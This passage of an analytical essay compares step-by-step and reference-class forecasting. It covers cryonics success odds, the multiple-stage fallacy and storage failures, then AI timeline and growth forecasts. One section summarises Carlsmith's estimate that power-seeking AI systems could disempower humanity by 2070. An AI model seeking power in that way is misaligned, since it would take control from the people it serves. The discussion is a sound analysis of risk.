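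Another objection is that the important details may be too small to see. The strength of a synapse depends partly on the number and state of its receptor proteins, and the electron microscope images that won the prizes don't show most of those molecules. Fixation probably keeps most proteins close to where they were, so a better instrument might read them later. But nobody has checked this across a whole brain.

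Sceptics also point to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has built a full emulation of it. The median neuroscientist in the survey expected one around 2045. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, so it contains much less than a well-preserved brain would. Even so, the long delay shows that a wiring diagram is only a small part of what an emulation needs. Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. A model based on a map of its brain partly reproduced its feeding behaviour, as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note, but feeding is an instinct rather than something an individual fly remembers.

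### Could anyone repair or read it?

A future technology might repair the original tissue, or scan it and run an emulation. Repair would require removing the cryoprotectant, fixing damage in tens of billions of neurons, and working out where broken parts belonged. Living cells contain molecules that repair DNA and replace damaged proteins, so physics permits repair at the molecular scale. But cells don't carry a plan of the brain's original wiring, and no known mechanism could restore that wiring.

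Scanning is closer to what people can already do. Mapping a small region of a mouse's brain in detail took about seven years, Shafaq News reports, and a human brain is roughly a thousand times larger than a mouse's. The median neuroscientist gave a 50% chance of human emulation by about 2125 and 10% by 2075. Like the RAND panels' forecasts, these dates are mostly guesses about work nobody knows how to do.

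Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, have generally distanced themselves from cryonics. In 1982, the Society for Cryobiology adopted a rule that allowed it to expel members who froze dead people in the hope of reviving them. In a milder 2018 position statement, the society respected people's freedom to choose cryonics, but said that the knowledge needed to revive a whole mammal doesn't exist and called cryonics speculation or hope, not science. Supporters can accept that the knowledge doesn't exist, because they expect it to come later. The society is right that there is no evidence for the complete procedure, but this doesn't tell us how likely the individual premises are. Some of the best evidence for those premises comes from cryobiologists such as Fahy.

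### Would it be the same person?

Even if someone wakes up with the patient's memories and character, critics say that person could still be a copy. In the 1950s, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who suddenly seemed to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. If that could happen to him, it could happen to his brother too, and they can't both be Guy Fawkes. So having the right memories isn't enough to make someone the same person. This problem applies directly to emulations, because someone could run two copies at once.

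Derek Parfit replied to this kind of argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He agreed that two copies can't both be identical to the original, but argued that we should care about having someone in the future with the right psychological connections to us, rather than about identity. He also argued that having two such successors is not as bad as having none. On this view, a good emulation is about as good as ordinary survival. Many people find this hard to believe, particularly when they imagine the original still alive and watching the copy.

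No experiment could settle the question. The revived patient would sincerely claim to be the original in either case.

The objection is much weaker if doctors repair and restart the original brain. Few people think Bågenholm died in the stream and somebody else left the hospital. A vitrified brain would be a longer and colder version of her case, provided the repairs didn't replace too much of it. Fixed brains have the best evidence of preserved structure, but fixation looks so hard to undo that its supporters usually expect to rely on scanning. So a person who thinks an emulation would be someone else has little reason to choose fixation, and must hope instead that doctors can one day repair a brain vitrified without fixative.

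## Estimating cryonics step by step

A cryonics patient needs more than a well-preserved brain to be revived. Supporters and sceptics have both tried to calculate the overall chance of success with a *step-by-step estimate*. They list everything that must happen, judge the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply the probabilities. People use the same method for many other questions. Joe Carlsmith, for example, used it to estimate the risk from power-seeking AI.

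For three steps A, B and C, the formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

where P(B|A) is the chance of B if A has happened, and P(C|A,B) is the chance of C if both A and B have happened. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of prompt preservation. If that goes well, there is a 50% chance that the provider lasts long enough, and if that goes well too, a 25% chance of revival. The total is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. The formula is a theorem of probability, so if the answer is wrong, either one of the inputs is wrong or the list has left out another way to succeed.

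### Published estimates

*Will Cryonics Work?* (Harris, 1989) gives an early step-by-step estimate. Harris, a physician, used an equation that the chemical engineer Dale Warren had recently proposed, and compared it to the Drake equation for the number of detectable alien civilisations. He counted cryonics as a success if an ageless being would one day have at least half of the patient's memories and feel like the same person. This required 13 things to go right. Harris gave each of them one probability for his optimistic moods and another for his pessimistic ones, which made the overall chance of success about 15% and 0.23% respectively.

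The two totals differ by a factor of 65. Harris's estimates differed most on whether the cryonics organisation would avoid collapsing from greed or incompetence, which he put at 60% in the optimistic case and 20% in the pessimistic one. They differed next most on whether humanity and the patients would survive the invention of nanotechnology, machines that build and repair things molecule by molecule. He thought revival would need such machines but feared that people would use them as weapons. Those two steps alone would make the optimistic total 7.5 times as high as the pessimistic one.

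Hanson made his own estimate in 2009. The spreadsheet *Cryonics Probabilties* lists his ten steps. He gave nine of them a probability of 80% each, and gave 50% to the other, that brain science would produce workable models of the relevant types of brain cell. Multiplied together, these come to 6.7%. In the same spreadsheet, two LessWrong users with shorter lists got 23% and 29%.

The spreadsheet belongs to Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk. His first attempt, in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, gave odds of 1 in 567. He then persuaded five other people to make their own estimates on a bus back from New York, as he describes in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012). They considered 24 ways in which cryonics could fail. For each one, everyone chose a number before anyone spoke, but they had heard each other's earlier answers, so the six estimates aren't independent.

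| Estimate | Steps | Chance of success | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, optimistic, 1989 | 13 | 15% | 1 in 7 |
| Harris, pessimistic, 1989 | 13 | 0.23% | 1 in 435 |
| Hanson, 2009 | 10 | 6.7% | 1 in 15 |
| Kaufman's group, highest, 2012 | 24 | 65% | 1 in 2 |
| Kaufman's group, middle four, 2012 | 24 | 2% to 20% | 1 in 44 to 1 in 5 |
| Kaufman himself, 2012 | 24 | 0.07% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Hanson, 2024 | 8 | 4% | 1 in 25 |

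The group disagreed most about whether current methods preserve enough of the brain. Kaufman gave this a 5% chance, while the others gave it between 40% and 100%. He had been more hopeful until he read a comment by a neuroscientist who studies synapses, who argued that much of the information about synapse strength disappears as soon as the membrane distorts. If Kaufman had said 67%, like one of the others, his overall odds would have been about 1 in 110. He would still have been the most pessimistic of the six, because he also had more doubts about whether the companies would survive and whether anyone would pay to extract the information.

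Merkle, in *Will Cryonics Work?*, puts the chance at 85% or higher. But he assumes good preservation, the expected progress in nanotechnology and no dystopian future, so his figure leaves out most of the steps that worried Harris and Kaufman. If those assumptions had a combined chance of 10%, his overall estimate would be at least 8.5%.

### Hanson's eight steps and the polls of 2024

In July 2024, Hanson added a new estimate of his own to *Cryonics Chances*. Multiplying his figures one at a time shows where the probability goes:

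| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The patient dies where a provider could act quickly | 90% | 90% |
| The provider turns up and does the job well | 90% | 81% |
| Preservation saves enough information | 50% | 40.5% |
| A civilisation able to revive people arises | 80% | 32.4% |
| It chooses to revive the patient | 90% | 29.2% |
| Organisations keep the patient safe until then | 15% | 4.4% |
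| The revived person has a decent life | 95% | 4.2% |
| The customer values that life enough now | 95% | 3.9% |

The total depends most on storage. If storage were certain to succeed, the total would rise from 4% to 26%, but if preservation were certain to save enough information, it would rise only to 8%. In 2009, Hanson gave an 80% chance that organisations would keep the patient frozen. Much of the drop since then is probably because he now expects a falling population to slow innovation for several centuries, so patients would have to stay frozen much longer.

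Hanson had also polled his online followers about each step and about the overall probability. The median answers were roughly 31% for each of the first two steps, 8.7% for saving enough information, 28% for a capable civilisation, 19% for that civilisation choosing to revive the patient and 2.7% for storage. These six figures multiply to about 1 in 83,000. Respondents worried least about the last two steps, which this figure leaves out. The product of all the medians was about one-sixtieth of the median answer for the overall probability.

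The use of medians doesn't easily explain this gap. Hanson estimated the medians by fitting lognormal curves, in which the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve. If the same people had answered every poll and their answers fitted such curves, the median of their individual products would equal the product of the medians. But the curves allow probabilities above 100%, and one fitted median exceeded that, so Hanson treats all these figures as very rough. People's views of the parts and of the whole seem inconsistent, but the polls don't show which are more accurate.

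Direct estimates also vary widely between groups. LessWrong's 2023 survey asked readers for the chance of revival if no global catastrophe destroyed civilisation first. *Cryonics p(success) estimates* reports a median of 5% among people with no interest in cryonics, 17.5% among those who had signed up, and 30%, the highest, among those who meant to sign up but kept putting it off.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

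Yudkowsky thinks that people who break a prediction into steps tend to get a probability that is much too low. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, which came to about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

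Trump's success doesn't prove that 2% was too low in August, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Silver more likely erred in the last two stages. Anyone who had already got through four stages was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and should have been given a better than 50% chance at the next one.

This is the first of the three errors that Yudkowsky describes, using the ordinary probability of a later step when the formula requires a conditional one. The error can be very large when the steps depend on something in common. Suppose a forecaster thinks the future is equally likely to be orderly or chaotic. Each of six steps has a 90% chance in an orderly future and a 10% chance in a chaotic one. Averaged over both futures, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

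½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

A patient who has passed five steps is almost certainly in the orderly future, so the chance of passing the sixth is close to 90%.

R. Michael Perry, a computer scientist, made a similar objection in an appendix to Harris's article. He thought most of Harris's social risks would rise or fall together. For example, if a large part of the population took up cryonics, legislators would be less likely to ban it and more people would be willing to pay for revivals. Perry replaced seven of the steps with a short model of how society might change and got an overall estimate of between 13% and 77%.

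Perry's model depended on a forecast that researchers had a 60% to 90% chance of being able to vitrify and revive a brain within 20 years. If they succeeded, he expected cryonics to become popular, with an 85% to 95% chance that social problems would not ruin it. If they failed, he put that chance at 1% to 50%. Nobody had revived a vitrified brain by 2009, and the vitrified mouse brains described earlier still fall well short. For a patient still in storage in 2009, his figures would give a total chance of 0.3% to 45%. He was right that the social risks are connected, but a model that connects them can still be badly wrong if it relies on one optimistic forecast.

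The second error Yudkowsky describes is forgetting that there may be several ways to succeed. Hanson's ten steps in 2009 described scanning the brain and running an emulation, while Harris's 13 relied on nanotechnology. Each list leaves out the other's route. If two independent routes had 5% and 3% chances of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8%.

The third error is to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who never goes above 80% will give any ten-step plan at most an 11% chance, and any 24-step plan less than 0.5%. Hanson's nine identical figures from 2009 look like the result of this habit. If he had used 90% for all nine, his total would have been 19%. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by adding steps.

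People have little feeling for the very small numbers that result. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, put different figures into his ten steps, including 0.1% for the models of brain cells, and described the product as around one in a billion, "which seems about right to me". The product was actually about 1 in 7 million, which is more than a hundred times larger and might have seemed about right to the reader too.

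### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky called Kaufman's cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy and advised people not to use the method at all. Kaufman replied to each point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

He had used conditional probabilities from the beginning and explained this in a footnote, but readers could easily miss it. One version of his spreadsheet gave a 40% chance that all cryonics companies would go out of business and a 10% chance that the customer's own company would. A reader objected that the second event must be at least as likely as the first. But the 10% applied only if at least one company survived, so the overall chance that the customer's company fails is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%.

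Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and adjust one's estimates enough, and said this was a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He gave physical repair, another route to revival, less than a 0.1% chance because the protective chemicals are so toxic. He admitted that the many "other" categories in his first version together gave a 75% chance of failure, and said he had since fixed this. He denied looking for reasons to say no. Before building the model, he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up, and he had hoped to reach it.

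Kaufman's case for the formula was strong. Others on LessWrong have also pointed out that it is true, and that people sometimes dismiss an estimate by naming the fallacy without finding a step whose probability is too low or a route that is missing. His case on physical repair was weaker. Toxic chemicals may stop cells from restarting on their own, but a technology that could rebuild cells might be able to deal with that.

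Kaufman's example of the method working was the *conversion funnel*. To predict how many visitors to its website will buy something, a business estimates how many will click on a product, how many of those will put it in the basket, and how many of those will pay. According to Kaufman, this does much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can usually measure every step on thousands of earlier visitors, so the funnel is good evidence for multiplying measured rates and little evidence for multiplying guesses.

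### What changes when people see a longer list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how a list of possible causes affects people's estimates. They showed experienced mechanics a *fault tree*, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with main branches for the battery, the ignition and so on. The mechanics estimated how many of 100 breakdowns would come from each branch. A second group saw the same diagram without three of its branches. They should have moved all the breakdowns from those branches into "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount. People who weren't mechanics noticed even less of what was missing.

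In other comparisons in *Fault trees*, adding detail to a branch had little effect, but splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. Kaufman's list has five ways that running a patient in simulation could fail: it might be impossible, undeveloped, illegal, uninteresting or too expensive. If each has a 10% chance, the combined chance of failure at that stage is 41%. Someone who considered all five together might have estimated 20%.

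Yudkowsky accused Kaufman of this kind of trick. The experiment supports him, but it also supports Kaufman, since people who see a short list tend to forget what is missing from it. Fischhoff and colleagues showed that estimates depend on how the list is drawn up, but not that the shorter list gives the more accurate answer.

A supporter of cryonics could exploit the effect in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who lists many routes to success, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds the probabilities up will get a total that is far too high.

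There is some evidence that people estimate better without breaking a question down. When a commenter on Hanson's blog raised this in 2009, Hanson checked a research review and agreed that people who directly estimated the chance of a broad event had done better than people who estimated its components. He called the finding striking, but said that estimating a chain of conditional probabilities was a different task. The components in those studies were different versions of one event, like the branches of the fault tree, whereas the components in cryonics are successive steps that must all succeed. The finding is still a reason not to assume that adding more questions will improve the estimate.

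### Patients lost in storage

Records can replace guesses for a few of the steps. Perry (1992) compiled a history of the patients whom early organisations failed to keep frozen, and later updated it. Of 17 people frozen through 1973, only one is still in storage.

That patient is James Bedford, who went into storage in 1967. His son moved him from one facility to another for about two decades before handing him over to Alcor. Inside Science reports that an inspection in 1991 found no obvious deterioration.

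The others mostly depended on relatives to keep paying. One son moved to Australia and stopped. A mother moved her son's capsule from New York to California because storage there was cheaper, and he later thawed. At Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, Robert Nelson kept patients in an underground vault and ran out of money. Nine people thawed there, including two children. Nelson quietly let the first four thaw, probably by the end of 1971. He didn't check a second capsule often enough, and it had been without liquid nitrogen for a long time before anyone noticed that it had failed.

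Storage could fail even when money wasn't the problem. Nicholas DeBlasio looked after his wife and another patient in a vault in New Jersey. The capsule had no instruments, and ice kept forming on its lid. Someone broke the ice with a heavy tool, which damaged the vacuum insulation. After further failures, DeBlasio buried both patients in 1980.

Perry counted perhaps five or six later losses among people frozen after 1973. One was a woman Alcor froze in 1990 who, it turned out, had written in her will that she didn't want to be frozen. A court ordered her burial in 1994.

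The early record is too pessimistic for someone signing up now. Providers no longer rely mainly on relatives' monthly payments, and their tanks tolerate neglect better. A commenter on Hanson's blog, citing Alcor, wrote that a tank needs no electricity and takes at least 90 days to boil dry if unattended. But a large fund creates a different risk. Harris worried that managers who lived well off its interest might keep postponing revival while they studied the problem further.

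The later record looks much better. About 500 people are now in storage. If we roughly assume that they have been there for ten years on average, that makes 5,000 patient-years with about six losses, or roughly 0.1% a year.

This rate is probably too low, because the patients' fates aren't independent. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute each had around 200 patients in October 2024, according to Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024). If either organisation collapsed and nobody took over its tanks, losses would rise from about six to more than 200 in a few months. Thousands of patient-years at two organisations provide evidence about accidents and family disputes, but very little about bankruptcy.

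### How long organisations last

If a patient has the same chance r of being lost every year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. Small differences in r matter a great deal over a long wait:

| Chance of loss per year | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
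| 4% | 13% | 2% | 0.03% |

Hanson's and Harris's guesses about storage in the table are closer than their totals. Hanson's 15% chance of surviving storage corresponds to a loss rate of 1.9% a year if the wait is 100 years, and 0.9% if it is 200. Harris had separate steps for internal collapse, social upheaval and a legal ban. Together they give a 49% chance of survival in his optimistic case and 10% in his pessimistic one, or loss rates of 0.7% and 2.3% a year over a century.

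Alcor was incorporated on 23 February 1972, according to its magazine *Cryonics* (2021), and has survived for 54 years. By Laplace's rule, under the same assumptions as before, an organisation that has survived n years has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of surviving m more. For Alcor this gives 52% for the next 50 years, 35% for the next 100 and 22% for the next 200. These chances fall more slowly than those in the table because the rule treats the yearly risk as unknown, and each further year of survival makes it more likely that the risk was low all along.

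But we are looking at Alcor because it survived. Perry describes three public organisations that handled or sponsored freezings in the 1960s, all of which stopped within little more than a decade. Counting them with Alcor gives three closures in roughly 80 combined years of operation, or about 4% a year. Including the Cryonics Institute and other surviving providers would lower this rate again. One of the three was also a wigmaker's two-year venture in freezing bodies, and it is doubtful whether that belongs in the same class as Alcor today.

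A company's closure also doesn't necessarily mean its patients are lost. Bedford stayed frozen after the first company that stored him closed, but Louis Nisco, another of its patients, went to Nelson and thawed at Chatsworth. So a patient needs an unbroken succession of competent custodians. No particular company has to last, and even a long-lived one can't guarantee that succession.

A longer record would have to come from other kinds of institution, which raises the reference class problem again. Cryonicists might choose universities and religious orders that are many centuries old, while sceptics might choose small charities that depend on a few enthusiasts. A list of old universities leaves out those that closed, so it can't give a survival rate. A fair comparison would start with every institution of some kind founded in, say, 1850, including the forgotten ones, and count how many still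 kept their original promises a century later.

Hanson would avoid relying on institutions. If a fixative held the brain's proteins in place, he argues, families could keep patients close to room temperature or hide them in permafrost, and no company would have to refill a tank. He thinks this would raise his total estimate from 4% to 18%. If only the storage step changed, its probability would have to rise from 15% to about 68% to produce that increase. But without deep cold, the fixative would have to prevent centuries of decay almost by itself.

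### How many patients are preserved in time

Harris reported that about 68% of the patients since 1967 for whom there was information had spent less than two hours warm and without blood flow, as had 100% of those since 1981. Hanson's poll respondents were much more pessimistic, with medians for the first two steps that multiply to about 10%. Hanson says that actual cryonics data show far fewer failures, but he also asks cryonics organisations to publish authoritative figures, so his own 81% doesn't come from a public record of that kind.

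Harris's 68% covers only people who became patients, so it leaves out members who died at sea or whose relatives had them cremated. It also counts anything under two hours as prompt, compared with about 14 minutes in Nectome's pig experiments. A better figure would be the share of members who died in a given decade whose preservation began within a stated time.

Even so, we can put the records into Hanson's estimate. Suppose 68% replaces his first two steps, and the other chances stay the same except for storage. The surveyed neuroscientists' median date for human emulation was about 2125, so a wait of 100 years is a reasonable middle case. With a 1% yearly risk of loss, the overall chance is 8%. A wait of 50 years at 0.1% would make it 21%, and 200 years at 2% would make it 0.4%.

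All three totals still include Hanson's 50% estimate for saving enough information, which no record of stored patients can confirm. Replacing it with the 8.7% from his poll would reduce the middle total from 8% to 1.4%.

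## Forecasting advanced AI by both methods

Unlike forecasts about cryonics, some forecasts about AI have already come true or failed. Most of these were about test scores. The boldest forecasts based on past cases concern much larger changes, such as a new rate of economic growth.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's comparison of AI with farming and industry came from a statistical model of the world economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided the last two million years into a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. Nobody measured world output for most of that time, so he relied mainly on figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had worked out from estimates of population. The simpler version of the model adds several exponential curves together:

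| What was growing | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Early industry | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The top row shows the size of the largest brains, not output. Hanson didn't name the 58-year period, which seems to be included only because the move from farming to industry was gradual.

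Hanson forecast the next period by assuming that growth would speed up by the same factor as in one of the earlier changes. The change from hunting to farming made the economy's doubling time about 270 times shorter. With the same speedup from a doubling time of 15 years, the economy would double about every 20 days. Using each of the four earlier changes, he got doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

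Hanson's better-known forecast, a doubling time of one or two weeks, comes from a version of the model in which old and new kinds of growth can help or replace each other. This version has no 58-year period and gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy is still gradually approaching. The earlier changes imply a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "remarkably precise", but the precision depends on the choice of curve, since two versions that fit the data about equally well give answers ranging from nine days to four years.

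The dates are even less certain. If industry lasts until it has produced as much growth as one of the earlier periods did, the simpler version puts the next change in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, and the other version puts it in 1976, 1996 or 2072. Hanson also fitted both versions to data from before 1900 and used them to predict growth over the next century. Output actually grew 37-fold. The simpler version predicted 35-fold, and the other version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. This test shows that the simpler version could predict growth once industry was under way, but not that either version could have predicted industry from the record of hunting and farming.

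A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* pointed out that even if the model is right, a few transitions provide very little information about the time between them. Another commenter, who had written his own paper modelling long-run growth, responded to *Does economic history point toward a singularity* by saying that the data are so bad that the mathematics may add little to an informal argument. In *The great cycle rule*, Hanson accepts that we can't be very sure of such patterns, but thinks it would be crazy to ignore them.

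The growth figures aren't about AI, so Hanson needed a causal argument to connect them to it. He argued that computers could replace most human labour. Yudkowsky's rival class, which contains the origin of life and the arrival of human design, doesn't give a growth rate or a date. The only lesson he drew from it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* was that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. Hanson forecast faster growth across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky forecast that a single AI would improve itself and leave everyone else behind.

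### Davidson's count of failed years

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used past cases to make a more cautious forecast of when anyone would build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and since then had learned only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI didn't exist yet.

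If every year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, after 64 years of failure. But the rule starts at 50%, which would have meant a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years of research. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower starting chance, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

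With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

He chose 1/300 by looking at four reference classes. The one he found most informative was technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years, and lowered his estimate because the list left out failures. The second class was developments that transformed work and society. He assumed there had been two, which suggested a starting chance below 1/130. The third was notable open conjectures. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of them each year, but he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI. He used the last class, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, to check that he wasn't expecting too many breakthroughs at once. He called all four arguments weak and thought a reasonable person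 could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. The number of AI researchers and the amount of computing power they use have grown quickly, so counting trials by either measure puts more of them in each future year. His central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% if he counts researchers' work and 15% if he counts computing power. After combining the different versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. The choice between years and computing power depends on the causal question of whether limited computing power has held back AGI.

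In the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, published by Open Philanthropy, a reader suspected that he was counting the same failures twice. We know that AGI is very hard partly because decades of work haven't produced it, and this could already have influenced his low starting probability. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked very ambitious even in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he admitted that knowing about the failures might have made his starting range too low.

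The method gives a lower probability today than it did five years earlier, which is strange given how much AI has improved. At the start of 2026 there were 69 failed years and 11 left until the end of 2036, so the 4.2% falls to 11/379, or 2.9%. During those five extra years, AI systems went from solving very few problems from school mathematics contests to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Davidson deliberately left out this kind of progress because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could change, so his figures are a poor final forecast.

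### How often technologies jump

Past cases can also help forecast whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly produced more progress than another century of the earlier trend would have. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were some 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best chemical explosives.

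On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or roughly 1% per decade. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that this is probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers mostly investigated trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends they examined, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump.

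Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the sizes of earlier warships fit a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a finite date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Grace's explanation of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is more useful than the average rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to do so, in 1919, went about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted it. AI could likewise improve steadily at most parts of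 a job and have little effect until it can do the last one. To predict this, a forecaster would need knowledge of the job that a count of past jumps doesn't provide.

### How long new technology takes to spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a sudden advance in the laboratory may take decades to change the economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. But they distinguish inventing AI methods from turning them into products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work.

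Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners got the full benefit only when they rearranged their buildings and production lines to suit electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay in AI. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

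This is a forecast from a few well-studied cases, supported by a causal explanation of the delay. The explanation fits hospitals, courts and factories well, because mistakes there have serious consequences and many people have to agree to a change. It is weaker for the companies that build AI, which are the subject of the most dramatic causal forecasts. These companies can use a new model before they sell it, and they have strong reasons to do so.

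### AI that speeds up AI research

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. In the story, a leading company trains AI to do AI research. The AI helps build a better successor, which speeds up the research further. By March 2027, the company has the programming labour of 50,000 copies of its best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast. By September, its AI makes a year's worth of normal progress every week, and AI far beyond human ability follows before the end of the year. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 a likely year for this, but his median was 2028.

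The main dispute is over how much research speeds up when programming takes little time. Researchers also have to run experiments, which need scarce computing power. If programming takes up three-quarters of a project and the rest can't go any faster, even instant programming speeds up the project only fourfold. The scenario accounts for this limit, and the extra labour in March 2027 makes progress only about four times as fast. Sceptics expect experiments to limit the speedup even more.

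In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model had. The group said this was mostly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the programming. A causal forecast can therefore move by years when forecasters revise one assumption that nobody can yet measure well.

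### Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about what could happen after someone builds very capable AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His step-by-step estimate had six steps:

| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
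| People can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically in the world | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

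Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Reviewers who put their own figures into his six steps got very different totals. The philosopher David Thorstad got 0.00002%, while Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got at least 77%. Soares thought the list of steps pushed people towards low answers, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

As with AI forecasts, cryonics estimates vary because no records exist for the steps people disagree about most. Carlsmith's method still helps find those steps. Two people with overall estimates of 1% and 50% may agree that companies will build powerful AI and differ mainly on how hard it is to make that AI safe.

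### Extending the trend in task length

Many recent forecasts use a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

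METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Going from a horizon of 320 minutes to one working month, or about 167 hours, takes about five doublings. A model would reach that horizon in early 2027 at the faster rate, or in the middle of 2028 at the slower one.

So far the faster rate has been more accurate. Applied from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, it implies a horizon of about 9 hours by early February 2026, while the slower rate implies about 7. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month. This one comparison can't show much, because METR corrected its method in March 2026, lowering the figures for some recent models by up to 20%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, between METR's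 two rates.

METR has since had trouble measuring the best models. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks.

This kind of forecast falls between the two methods. It uses recorded outcomes, but the models are successive points on one trend, not independent cases from a reference class. A forecaster also needs a causal reason to pick this trend over others. Someone who instead extends the growth of the American economy, which has averaged roughly 2% per person for more than a century, will forecast nothing unusual. Forecasters prefer task length because longer tasks are closer to real jobs, including AI research. They expect the trend to continue because companies keep spending more on computing power and research. Both claims may be right, but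 the graph doesn't establish either.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer can usually check the answer and the model doesn't have to deal with colleagues. Many jobs require a success rate higher than 50%, and horizons are considerably shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

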